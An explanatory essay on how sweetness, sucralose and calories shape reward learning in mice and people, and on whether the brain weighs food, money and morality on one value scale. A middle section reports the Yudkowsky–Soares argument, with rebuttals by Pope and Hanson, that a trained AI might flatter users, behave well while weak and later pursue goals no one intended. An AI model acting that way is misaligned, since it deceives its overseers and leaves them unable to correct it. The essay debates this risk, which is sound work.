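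Chakravartti and colleagues also report that women's brains responded more strongly than men's. But for sucralose against sucrose, the estimated difference was slightly larger in men and narrowly missed statistical significance. *Obesity and Sex-Related Associations With Differential Effects of Sucralose vs Sucrose*, an earlier report from the same trial, provides better evidence because it directly tested whether the sexes differed. When women looked at pictures of food, their orbitofrontal cortex responded more after sucralose than after sucrose, while men's showed no significant difference.

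Hunger can also change how people respond to sweetness before any calories arrive. In Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *An exploratory study of sweetness preference*, 30 people tasted three equally sweet solutions (sugar, sweeteners and a mixture of the two), once when hungry and once when full. Hunger made people like all three more, but it didn't increase their liking for the sugar solution more than for the others. In the experiment by Dore and colleagues, by contrast, fasting shifted mice from sucralose with laser stimulation towards sugar. But those mice could tell the drinks apart and had 20 minutes to drink, while Jiang's participants had ten-millilitre samples that they couldn't tell apart. Hunger seems to have made sweetness itself more appealing to the participants, at least for the first few mouthfuls.

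### Do people learn to stop wanting sweeteners?

Mice given both sugar and sweetener come to prefer the sugar within a day or two. If people learn the same way, someone who switches to diet drinks should gradually lose interest in them as her brain learns that the sweetness brings no energy.

The most direct test is Griffioen-Roose, Smeets and colleagues (2013), *Effect of Replacing Sugar with Non-Caloric Sweeteners in Beverages*. Forty adults came to the laboratory before breakfast on weekdays for four weeks and drank a soft drink sweetened with either sugar or sucralose, having each version ten times. Coloured labels let them tell the drinks apart, but the researchers did not tell them that only one contained sugar. The men's servings contained 160 kilocalories with sugar and none with sucralose. The same people also did the experiment with yoghurt drinks, where both versions supplied some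 energy.

People's responses to the soft drink and yoghurt with sweetener did not change significantly over the four weeks. The researchers had expected people to like the soft drink less, but not the yoghurt. Before and after the four weeks, they asked participants how much they liked and wanted each drink, had them choose between the drinks, secretly measured how much they drank and timed their responses in a word-and-picture task. They also scanned the brains of 18 participants. People preferred the sugar versions overall, but that preference did not grow with experience. The dairy company FrieslandCampina made the drinks and had a researcher on the team.

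Ten servings may be too few for people to revise their estimates measurably. In the earlier example, a mouse with a learning rate of 0.5 would close 99.9 per cent of the gap between its old and new estimates after ten drinks. With a learning rate of 0.02, it would close only 18 per cent, a change that a study of 40 people could easily miss. Adults have tasted sweet things thousands of times, so they probably revise their estimates slowly. Griffioen-Roose and colleagues also point out that what people had learned about sweet drinks earlier in life might have affected the results.

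In *Short-Term Consumption of Sucralose with, but Not without, Carbohydrate*, Dalenberg, Patel and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea, that sweetness without energy weakens the brain's response to sweet taste. They divided 45 adults into three groups and gave each person seven drinks over about two weeks. One group's drinks contained sucralose, another's contained sucrose, and the third's contained sucralose with maltodextrin, a carbohydrate that supplies energy but doesn't taste sweet. If the idea was right, the brain's response to sugar should have weakened in the group that had sucralose alone.

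It didn't, and none of the groups changed their preferred level of sweetness. The only brain effect was in the group that had sucralose with maltodextrin. In that group, people whose insulin response to glucose had increased more showed a larger fall in the response of the midbrain, striatum and insula to the taste of sugar. But when the researchers compared the three groups' brain responses directly, no difference was significant after statistical correction. The result is a correlation within one group of about 15 people, and it doesn't show whether the change in insulin caused the change in the brain or the reverse. Dalenberg and colleagues say only that the weaker response might reflect less dopamine. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers have disputed the study's interpretation, particularly because of its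 choice of comparison drink.

Much longer exposure to sweetness doesn't seem to change how much people like it. In *The Sweet Tooth Trial*, Cad, Mars and colleagues supplied 180 adults with about half their food for six months. Sweet items made up 7 per cent of the supplied food and drink for one group, 35 per cent for another and 80 per cent for the third. At each assessment, participants rated six foods and drinks, each at five levels of sweetness. Changes in their liking for sweet taste did not differ between the groups. After the trial, they went back to eating about as much sweet food as before, without being told to.

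This is good evidence that changing how much sweet food adults eat doesn't by itself change how much they like sweet tastes. It is weaker evidence about sweeteners, because the sweet foods included sugar, fruit and dairy as well as calorie-free products. The trial varied how often people tasted sweetness, but not how reliably calories followed the taste.

An earlier trial at the Monell Center, which studies taste and smell, had a similar outcome. Today's Dietitian reports that after three months on a low-sugar diet, people quickly returned to their previous sugar intake once they could choose for themselves. Their judgements of how sweet things tasted also returned to what they had been before the diet. However, some other long-term trials have found that sweeteners alter people's preference for sweet foods, according to *Hunger makes all sweetness more rewarding* (Dolan, 2026), a news report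 on Jiang's study.

Food preferences can change within two months, so these trials may have been long enough to find an effect. Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues gave 49 adults a yoghurt twice a day for eight weeks in *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing* (2023). About half got a yoghurt high in fat and sugar, and the rest got one with the same energy but little fat or sugar. The first group came to want fat-free pudding less, and their brains responded more strongly to a milkshake. Their liking for apple juice with different amounts of sugar stayed the same, so liking for sweetness may be harder to change than liking for fat.

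Jiang's study gives a rough idea of what years of sweetener use might do. Half of the participants regularly had calorie-free sweetened drinks and rarely had sugary ones, and the other half did the opposite. Both groups liked the test solutions equally, but the sweetener users had a stronger response in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with self-control. The team measured this by shining near-infrared light through the skull, and had to discard some people's data because hair blocked the light. With 15 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. It could also have existed before the habit, since people who watch what they eat may be more likely to choose diet drinks. The sweetener group would also have lacked anyone who had learned to dislike sweeteners, because they would have stopped buying them.

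None of these trials repeats the mouse experiments in people. Even committed diet cola drinkers eat fruit, bread and desserts, and probably have other food with the cola, so they still get sweetness and energy close together. If the brain learns about sweetness in general, the rest of the diet could keep sweetness appealing. If it learns about each drink separately, ten breakfasts should have had some effect on the sucralose drink's appeal, unless people learn very slowly or enjoy sweetness whether or not energy follows.

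## Is liking a calorie-free sweetener a mistake, and by what standard?

Whether enjoying a diet drink is an error depends on the standard used. A common explanation is that it is one, because sweetness used to mean energy and sucralose fools the brain by tasting sweet without supplying any. A can of diet cola supplies almost none of the energy that probably made a sweet tooth useful to the drinker's ancestors, part of what her reward circuits respond to, and everything she wanted when she bought it.

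### Three standards

Human ancestors who could taste sugar presumably did better than those who couldn't. Two genes, TAS1R2 and TAS1R3, help people taste sweetness, and most other vertebrates, from fish to bats, have them too, according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens. Genes without an important function tend to decay as species evolve. These two have lasted for hundreds of millions of years, so detecting sugar must have been very useful.

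If a taste for sweetness was worth having because sugar contains energy, diet cola fails by the standard of natural selection. However, energy mattered only because it helped animals to survive and reproduce. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that where food is plentiful, a strong taste for sugar leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility. Someone who switches to sucralose might therefore leave more descendants. The first verdict is based on what sweet food supplied in the past, and the second on how the drink affects reproduction now. Neither gives a diet cola drinker much reason to change her habits if she isn't trying to have as many children as possible.

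Her reward circuits respond to sweetness on the tongue and, if she is like a mouse, to glucose in the gut. Sucralose supplies the sweetness but not the gut signal that makes mice prefer sugar. Responding to sucralose isn't obviously a mistake. The response is a false alarm only if it is an estimate of something else, such as how much nourishment is coming. Similarly, when a branch blows against a doorbell, the bell works as wired, and the ring is a false alarm only because people take it to mean a visitor.

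The woman knows what is in the can. She wants sweetness without energy, and she gets it. She could be wrong about the cola's effects, for instance if she expects it to keep her slim, but that wouldn't make it a mistake to like it. An exhausted hiker who needed sugar and picked up the same can would have made a mistake.

### Sweetness as an advance payment

Whether the circuits' response is an estimate is partly a scientific question. Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1997 paper on prediction errors, thinks it is an estimate. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) starts from the slowness of digestion. Signals from the gut about a food's worth arrive only after the food has been processed. By then the animal has done many other things, so it is hard to learn which action to repeat. Taste and smell provide an immediate guess, which Dayan compares to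 a loan that has to be paid back in good time. The guess is usually good, and when it is wrong, the later signals from the gut should determine what the animal goes on choosing.

The idea comes from a technique called reward shaping, in which engineers add extra rewards along the way so that a program learns faster. Extra rewards can backfire. Dayan mentions a simulated bicycle that ended up riding in tiny circles, because its designers had rewarded it for moving towards its destination and hadn't penalised it for moving away. Andrew Ng and colleagues proposed a safer version, potential-based shaping, which changes the prediction error to:

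δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

The new term, φ, gives each situation a number as a hint about how much reward lies ahead. (Dayan leaves out the discount on later reward.) Only changes in φ enter the equation, so the learner loses any gain from a rise in φ when φ falls back. The bicycle's gains on the way out would therefore be cancelled on the way back.

Suppose φ is 0 before a drink, rises to 1 when something sweet touches the tongue, and returns to 0 once digestion is over. Suppose too that the calories in a sugary drink have a reward of 1. With sugar, the rise in φ adds 1 at the first taste. The calories later add another 1 just as the fall in φ subtracts 1, so the total is 1. Sucralose also adds 1 at the first taste, but it has no calories to offset the later subtraction, so its total is 0. If sweetness is instead a reward in its own right, nothing is subtracted later. The total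 is then 2 for sugar, one for taste and one for calories, and 1 for sucralose.

The table shows how each can's value, at the moment the drinker sees it, would change with experience. She starts with no expectations, and her learning rate is 0.5.

| What sweetness is | Drink | After 1 drink | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advance | Sugar | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
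| An advance | Sucralose | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| A reward in itself | Sugar | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.99 |
| A reward in itself | Sucralose | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

If sweetness is rewarding because it predicts calories, a first drink sweetened with sucralose would be as rewarding as one sweetened with sugar. The missing calories would register only later, during digestion, and it would take several more drinks before the sight of the can predicted less reward.

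Dayan simulated something similar with three flavours. One was nutritious but not sweet, and its value climbed slowly to a high level. One was very sweet but had no nutrients, and its value shot up and then sank to 0. The third was moderately sweet and moderately nutritious, and the model learned its value quickly because the taste predicted the nutrients correctly. As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run this experiment on animals.

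He also tried a version in which the hint from taste faded before digestion had finished. The value of a nutritious food then rose quickly, dipped for a while and recovered. So a temporary loss of interest in a new drink would not show that the drink lacked calories.

### Does the appeal last?

In the example, sugar ends up 1 ahead of sucralose on either account, so the comparison that matters is with plain water, and whether a sweetener keeps any advantage over it.

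In the 2008 experiment, normal mice drank more sucralose than water. A stricter test comes from mice whose gut signal could no longer affect their choices. If sweetness were rewarding only because it predicts a later reward, and only the gut signal supplied that reward, these mice should have lost interest in sugar as well as sweetener. Yet the mice with silenced brainstem cells and the mice without MCH neurons still preferred both to water. Sugar in the blood might have supplied the later reward by another route, but that wouldn't explain the preference for sweetener. These results suggest that sweetness is at least partly a reward in itself, though the animals may not have had enough time to learn that the later reward was missing.

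The human evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the six-month trial of sweet diets measured liking. In Dayan's model the advance itself stays the same, so a person could still find sucralose pleasant after losing the urge to drink it. He notes that sickness can turn liking for a food into disgust, but learning about its nutrients changes liking much less than wanting. The trial's steady ratings are therefore compatible with his view.

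Griffioen-Roose and colleagues also measured wanting and choice and found no decline after ten servings, but slow learning explains that even more easily in Dayan's model. If someone already values a sweet drink at 1 and learns at a rate of 0.02, ten calorie-free cans lower that value only to 0.98, because the missing calories have hardly begun to affect the value of seeing the can. After a year of daily cans, the value would be about 0.005.

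People who have enjoyed diet cola for years therefore seem to be better evidence against the loan hypothesis than any of the trials, although cola often contains caffeine and other food may interfere with the learning. Dayan cites experiments in which animals ate nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart and often failed to learn which pellet was nutritious. If people are no better at this, someone who drinks diet cola with lunch could mistakenly learn that the cola is nutritious. A proper test would need people who drank a distinctive sweetener on its own, hours from any meal, for months.

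*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) takes the opposite view to Dayan's. It treats certain tastes as goals specified by genes, with hunger adjusting how rewarding they are, and it holds that liking something and wanting it normally go together. On this view, liking a taste doesn't have to be justified by the nutrients that follow, so lasting enjoyment of sucralose needs no special explanation. The rats that licked their lips at sugar but never sought it don't refute the link between liking and wanting, because they had lost nearly all their striatal dopamine and the claim is about normal animals. But the theory still needs a separate signal from nutrients to explain why mice that can't taste sweetness learn to prefer sugar.

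The two accounts can also be combined. If 0.6 of the value of sweetness is an advance and 0.4 is a reward in itself, sucralose ends up with a value of 0.4 and sugar with 1.4. This mixture would fit the animal results about as well as the view that sweetness is entirely a reward. The view that sweetness is entirely an advance fits them worst.

Even if liking were purely a loan, the circuits would not have a perfect standard of nourishment. Dayan treats the gut's signal as the true worth of a food, but he notes that fructose, which the liver can readily turn into fat, seems to produce little of that signal. The mice in Tan's experiment came to prefer a form of glucose that their bodies couldn't burn. The gut's signal is evidently another estimate, made later than the tongue's and from better information. At the end of his essay, Dayan suggests that the brain may receive no external reward at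 all. It may have only inherited estimates of something like life expectancy, some based on taste and some on the state of the body. In that case, liking sucralose is a mistake only in the sense that one estimate disagrees with a later one.

### Sucralose as an argument about AI

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use sucralose to argue that training a mind does not determine what it will want later. In their analogy, natural selection trained humans to reproduce, but people ended up wanting sweet food, among many other things, and later invented calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of AI. A system that obeys while it is weak might later invent a "sucralose version of subservience", which would satisfy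 whatever it had come to want and be of no use to anyone else.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page in the book's online supplement, explains why this should happen. Animals had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. It was far easier for genes to link taste buds to an existing reward system than to build in a concept of healthy food and reward that. Taste was a good enough stand-in for nutrition until people could manufacture one without the other. Developers train an AI system by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares think this process similarly strengthens whatever simple drives happen to produce good scores, such as a drive to flatter users rather than help them as the developers wanted.

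They also deny that good behaviour during training is reassuring. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares imagines someone watching early humans. The observer might think that they cared about reproducing, or that they cared about other things that happened to lead to it. Either way, early humans would eat well and have children, so the observer can't tell which theory is right by watching them do so. A group's excitement over a honeycomb might be a hint, but the difference becomes obvious only when people can make new options for themselves.

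Yudkowsky had made the same argument earlier with ice cream. He said in an interview that people evolved to want strawberries, honey and freshly killed gazelle, and then ice cream turned out to suit their taste buds better than any of them. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) replied that nothing had gone wrong with the learning. Natural selection produced circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. When someone eats ice cream, the circuits activate and she becomes more inclined to seek it out again, as reinforcement learning predicts. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but admits that this is not easy.

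He also argues that the comparison matches up the wrong things. Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up a learning process, while a person's preferences are mostly in brain connections that form during her life. Ancient and modern humans are therefore like two separate training runs with different data, and they unsurprisingly ended up liking different foods. The worry about AI concerns a single system that developers train in one setting and then use in another. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also rejects the comparison with natural selection. A breeder can notice an unwanted trait and stop breeding from the animals that have it, but only if the trait appears in time.

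Several comments on Pope's post defend the original point. One says that a taste for nourishing food and a taste for anything like ice cream would have led early humans to the same foods, so no food available to them could have revealed which taste they had. A developer who can teach only by example has the same difficulty. Another says that an AI could avoid every bad action during training and still discover one afterwards, as people discovered ice cream. This reply is strongest for systems that keep learning once in use, because their developers would have chosen how reward works but not which events in the world would trigger it.

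### How much was predictable?

Pope explains why people like ice cream once it exists. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this explanation and still say that nobody could have predicted ice cream beforehand. In their book, aliens who know that humans crave sugar, fat and salt predict that the favourite treat will be raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes.

*And it was surprisingly good*, a blog post from November 2025, describes serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt to about ten people at a writing retreat. Of the six who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one scored them equally. Both foods averaged 8.5 out of 10. The tie means little, because the respondents were people willing to eat bear fat and were comparing it with a memory of ice cream, but the result does suggest that the aliens' guess was not absurd.

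The author thinks the argument still has some force, because shops sell ice cream and not bear fat. One reader replies that the aliens could have predicted this too, since cows are much easier to farm than bears and plant sugar is easier to produce than honey. Another answers that such reasoning is easy in hindsight. It seems that the general kind of food was predictable from the reward circuits, but that the particular product also depended on farming, refrigeration and history.

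How much this supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on how precisely developers need to predict what an AI will want. If developers could reliably predict the general kind of thing it would want, they could try to train systems whose wants were broadly good for people, without knowing the details. The book's conclusion needs the stronger claim that small differences in what an AI wants become disastrous once it is powerful enough to act on them, and the ice cream example is poor evidence for that claim.

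The economist Robin Hanson argues in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that this reasoning proves too much. If selection and training tell us almost nothing about what a changed mind will want, the same holds for our own distant descendants, whose culture and genes will also change. We would have to expect them to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker. Hanson doubts that past training is so uninformative, or that all influence over a mind must come early, since people might keep reacting to its behaviour and rewarding it for a long time. A reply beneath his post argues that minds are like engines, in that careful changes by someone who wants the engine to work may well succeed, but random changes will almost certainly break it. That answers Hanson only if changes to human descendants are more like careful design than changes to AI are, and much cultural change isn't designed by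 anyone.

The reviewer who defended sucralose on grounds of fertility adds that people don't want unlimited amounts of it, because many other desires compete with it, and that nobody starves because they are too busy eating sweetener. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this sort of argument fails for an AI if even one of its many wants is never fully satisfied. The taste for sucralose isn't an example of such a want.

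### What the gut adds to the dispute

The supplement's account of taste leaves out the gut, through which natural selection linked reward to something closer to nutrition than sweetness is, without giving animals any concept of health. In mice, at least, the gut therefore provides a check on sweetness, the stand-in for nutrition that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. This supports Pope's view that learning during life matters more than the analogy with natural selection allows. It also suggests that a later signal based on better information can correct a learner that starts out pursuing the wrong thing.

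But the gut's check is also only a proxy for energy, as the unusable glucose showed, and it hasn't stopped people from drinking diet cola. Someone who knew about the gut sensor and had seen the mouse results might have predicted confidently that calorie-free drinks would never sell, so diet cola illustrates unpredictability better than ice cream does. Sucralose is also a harder case for Pope. Ice cream contains plenty of energy, so his explanation works whether or not sweetness is rewarding only because it predicts calories. With sucralose, his explanation works only if sweetness is at least partly a reward in itself, or if the calories in other food maintain its appeal.

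Both sides mostly treat the sweetener as something that happens to a person's reward system, although knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, as acknowledged in a footnote in the supplement. The diet cola drinker acts on such knowledge and makes no mistake by her own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree, because they fear an AI that gets exactly what it wants. In their analogy, the developers are in the position of natural selection, so it doesn't help the developers that the drink meets the drinker's standard.

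## Does the human brain weigh food, money and morality on one scale?

A shopper buying a diet cola weighs sweetness against calories, and both against the price. She might also put the can back because her children are waiting outside, or return to the till because the cashier gave her too much change. These considerations have little in common, yet she can only do one thing at a time. Economists usually describe such choices as if people gave each option a single number and took the highest. Under the common-currency hypothesis, the brain really does convert unlike goods into one measure of subjective value, which is how much an option is worth to that person at that moment, and then compares the results.

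If the brain does use one scale, and moral considerations are on it too, an observer who found the scale could work out what someone's honesty is worth to them in dollars or in chocolate. *Representations of Value in the Brain*, a short introduction to the field, describes the excitement when neuroscientists began to find brain activity that varied with value. To serve as a common currency, this activity should rise with the value of every kind of good, both when a person is choosing and when she gets the outcome.

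### Money and juice

Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) tested these predictions in *The valuation system* by pooling 206 functional MRI studies with 3,857 participants. For each point in the brain, they counted how many studies had reported an effect within a centimetre of it. Of the 200 studies in which activity rose with value somewhere in the brain, 42 per cent reported a rise near a single point in the striatum, and 23.5 per cent near a single point in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The percentages are low partly because most studies were small, with a median of 17 participants, and could easily miss an effect.

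Eighty-two studies used money, and 33 used things people could enjoy in the scanner, such as juice, smells, music or attractive faces. In both sets, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lower striatum rose with value. Both areas responded when people were deciding and when they received the outcome.

This is good evidence that the brain treats cash and juice alike, but we can learn little from it about morality. Bartra and colleagues left social approval out of the comparison because they could not clearly class it as either money or a primary reward. They also excluded physical pain from the whole analysis.

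Food and money can activate the same brain region without being valued on the same scale. Each point in a brain scan contains many neurons, and those that respond to money could sit beside others that respond to food. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes overlap as consistent with a common currency but not enough to prove it. Two studies provide better evidence. In both, researchers used patterns of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to predict people's preferences across different kinds of goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions the idea of a common currency, describes another study in which activity at the back of this region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces.

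### Approval, donations and diets

In 2008 Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people as they won money and as they learned that others thought well of them. Both rewards activated overlapping parts of the striatum. In 2007 William Harbaugh and colleagues scanned 19 women while some of the money they had received for the experiment went to a food bank. Areas linked to reward became more active even when the payment was compulsory, like a tax, and more so when the women chose to give. Women whose brains responded more to the food bank's gains also gave more.

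These studies are small, and it is risky to infer from striatal activity that giving felt rewarding. Bartra and colleagues cite the donation study as an example of this inference, which they think is defensible only for a narrow part of the lower striatum, near the front. Elsewhere in the striatum, activity can also rise with the size of a loss.

Choosing for someone else may also involve a different code. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, people made choices for themselves and for others. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with value in both cases. But the researchers could detect a code for value that was the same in both cases only in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies above it.

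Dieting is a simpler case of weighing a pleasure against something a person endorses on reflection. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, asked 37 dieters to rate 50 foods for taste and for health. The dieters then chose between each food and one they had rated neutral on both, answering on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". The experimenters carried out one of these choices. Nineteen dieters rejected most foods they liked but considered unhealthy, and the other 18 chose by taste alone.

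In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with how strongly people wanted the food. In the dieters with self-control, it rose with both the food's taste and its healthiness, and in the others only with taste. People can't taste how healthy a food is and have to rely on their beliefs about it, so this activity can't just be a response to primary reinforcers. It seems to reflect the considerations that decide the person's choice.

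Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands and again found that activity in this region rose with how much people wanted a food. It also rose with how healthy the food was in the 15 people who showed self-control, but not in the other 65. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Hare and colleagues had not reported testing for one.

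The evidence was weaker for another of Hare and colleagues' original claims, that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps with self-control, adjusts the value signal so that health counts. They had looked at the point in that region with the strongest effect in each person. When Scholz and colleagues did the same, the region appeared more active when people resisted temptation. But the method produced the same result in white matter, the brain's wiring, where there should be no such effect. The effect disappeared when they averaged over the whole region.

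Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does not always reflect a dieter's goals. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* discusses cases in which the region kept responding to tastiness while people were trying to choose by another standard. Someone who inferred a dieter's values from this region's activity alone could therefore mistake a temptation for something the dieter values.

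### Values that people refuse to sell

Some people say that no amount of money would make them give up certain commitments. If the brain puts everything on one scale, these commitments should be at the top and produce the most activity in the value areas. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) scanned 32 adults as they read statements about themselves, some trivial, such as being a Pepsi drinker, and others serious, such as believing in God. The statements came in 62 pairs of opposites, and participants later chose one from each pair. After the scan, they could sell their answers for real money, but had to sign a document stating the opposite of each answer they sold.

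For each answer, participants either refused to sell or named a price from $1 to $100. They then rolled dice for a number up to 100. If the number was higher than their price, they sold the answer for that many dollars. This gives people a reason to name their true price. Someone who would accept $30 but asks for $60 gets no more money when she sells, and she misses every sale between $31 and $60.

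On average, participants, including 11 who took part outside the scanner, offered to sell 59 per cent of their answers. When they repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, 96 per cent of the answers they had refused to sell were the same. They explained 73 per cent of these choices in terms of right and wrong, compared with 28 per cent for the answers they had been willing to sell. In the scanner, statements about the values they later refused to sell had produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Earlier studies had linked these areas to moral judgement and to recalling rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people treat such values as rules rather than working out their costs and benefits.

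I doubt that the experiment shows this.

The final payment was the average over all 62 answers, sold and unsold, so refusing to sell one answer cost a participant about $1.60 at most. Some of the supposedly priceless values may simply have been worth more than that. The main comparison also combined each statement with its opposite. If activity in the value areas rises when a believer reads that she believes in God and falls when she reads that she doesn't, the two changes would cancel out, and the scan would show nothing unusual in those areas even if she valued her belief above everything else.

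Other studies of such commitments have not settled the matter. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. Their sacred values produced less activity than other values in several areas, including the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the ventrolateral area where Berns and colleagues found more. Both results could be right, because the tasks differed. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that researchers chose such participants for their extreme views, which limits how far the results apply to other people. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review, disagrees with Berns and colleagues, arguing that one general system encodes both moral and nonmoral values.

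Moral concerns may also work by changing what other things are worth. In *Moral transgressions corrupt neural representations of value* (2017), Molly Crockett and colleagues measured how much money people would give up to avoid electric shocks to themselves or someone else. Most people would give up more to spare the other person. Those with the strongest moral preferences had a weaker response in the dorsal, or upper, striatum to profit from harming others. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* adds that, in the same experiment, responses to the other person's pain in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex did not predict who would behave morally.

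One explanation is that these people value ten dollars less when they earn it by hurting a stranger than when they earn it by hurting themselves. This fits a single scale well, because morality would lower the value of the money without a separate system. But Bartra and colleagues found that activity in some areas, including the upper striatum, could rise with either gains or losses, so a weaker response in the upper striatum doesn't necessarily mean a lower value.

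*Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* found a mixture of shared and separate processing. Brain activity related to the number of lives a choice could save was not specific to moral problems, but activity related to harming one particular person was. Moral and financial choices probably share some brain processes, and nobody has yet shown that any value falls completely outside a common scale.

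### Dopamine during a bargaining game

Brain scans measure blood flow, but researchers can, in rare cases, measure dopamine itself during surgery. Some patients with Parkinson's disease are awake while surgeons implant electrodes to treat their symptoms. In *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context and value*, Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024) describe briefly inserting a carbon-fibre probe into the brains of four such patients, each during two operations. A statistical model trained on solutions of known chemicals used the current at the probe's tip to estimate dopamine and serotonin levels ten times a second.

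The patients played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $20 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In each operation, the patient responded to 30 offers they believed came from people and 30 from a computer. The offers were the same in both sets, but the patients accepted 75 per cent of the computer's and 50 per cent of those from people. Researchers usually attribute this difference to people caring about fairness when they deal with one another. These patients also knew they would not receive the money.

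Dopamine was higher overall when patients thought they were playing with people, but it did not differ between the offers they accepted and those they rejected. Brief changes in dopamine tracked the difference between each offer and the previous one. A $5 offer would therefore tend to raise dopamine after a $3 offer and lower it after an $8 offer. Serotonin tracked the size of the current offer.

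The dopamine result resembles a reward prediction error, with the previous offer as the prediction. Serotonin was a better indicator of how good an offer was, but neither chemical's overall level showed whether the patient would refuse. The evidence is limited because it comes from only four patients, all with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. The probe was also in a part of the substantia nigra that sends signals to other regions, so dopamine in the striatum might behave differently during the game.

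*Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals* (Davis, Perl and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from individual cells while surgical patients played a similar game. Probable dopamine neurons responded differently to offers above and below the norm the patient had come to expect, and the difference was larger when the other player was supposedly human. The recordings measure cell firing, not dopamine release, but they suggest that these neurons can respond to a social standard a person has learned, much as a finch's dopamine neurons respond to the song he is trying to match.

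### Reaching a goal as a reward

A learned standard could also be one that people set for themselves. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) looked at why people sometimes prefer the worse of two options. In an earlier experiment, 800 people learned about pairs of symbols. One symbol gave 10 points 25 per cent of the time and was the worse of its pair, while another, the better of its pair, gave 1 point 75 per cent of the time. When participants later chose between these two, they picked the first only 42 per cent of the time, although it gave an average of 2.5 points and the second gave 0.75.

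Molinaro and Collins proposed that people get a reward from the points and another from reaching their goal of picking the best option available:

reward = ω × goal + (1 − ω) × points

Here the goal term is 1 if the person reached the goal and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight the person gives it. In this experiment ω averaged 0.56. Suppose 10 points count as 1 and 1 point as 0.1, and the person reaches the goal whenever a symbol gives points. The first symbol is then worth 0.56 × 0.25 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.25. The second is worth 0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44 × 0.075 ≈ 0.45, so people should prefer it even though it gives fewer points on average.

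A rival explanation is that the brain rescales each outcome to fit the range on offer, which would also make 1 point feel like a lot when the alternative is nothing. The explanations differ when there are three options, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points for example. Rescaling gives the middle option a value of 0.5, while the goal model gives it no bonus because it isn't the best. The goal model did at least as well as rescaling across seven data sets, and it did better in a new experiment with three options, a replication and a control version.

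This evidence comes from choices alone, so it doesn't show where the brain might produce a reward for reaching a goal. But if the model is right, nobody could list what rewards a person without knowing what she is trying to do. Picking the best symbol is hardly one of her values, since she adopted that goal only for the experiment. The result is also compatible with the view that values are learned predictions of reward, provided that reaching a goal counts as a reward.

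### What else could the signal be?

Brain activity that researchers attribute to value could instead reflect attention. Winning $100 and losing $100 both grab attention, while winning or losing nothing does not. Bartra and colleagues found that activity in the anterior insula and much of the striatum rose with larger rewards and also with larger penalties. In an experiment that uses only rewards, the most valuable outcome is also the most striking, so researchers can't tell whether the activity reflects value or attention. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex looks more like a true value area, but few of the studies they reviewed tested whether it responds more to a small loss than to a large one.

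Confidence creates a similar problem, because people are usually surer of a choice when one option is much better. The five-point scale in the dieting experiment offers a partial check, since people are presumably confident about both "strong no" and "strong yes". If brain activity reflected only confidence, it should be high at both ends. In the original experiment, activity rose steadily from "strong no" to "strong yes". But when Scholz and colleagues averaged over the whole ventromedial area, the response to "strong no" did not fit the expected pattern.

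The signal might also reflect how useful something is for the task. Most experiments ask people to choose the item they like best, which makes the most valuable item the most relevant one. If the task is to choose the worst item, the least valuable one becomes the most relevant. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, report that people decide faster about highly valued items when choosing the best, but more slowly when choosing the worst. In another experiment they describe, people imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire, and their brain responses reflected how useful each object was for the current purpose.

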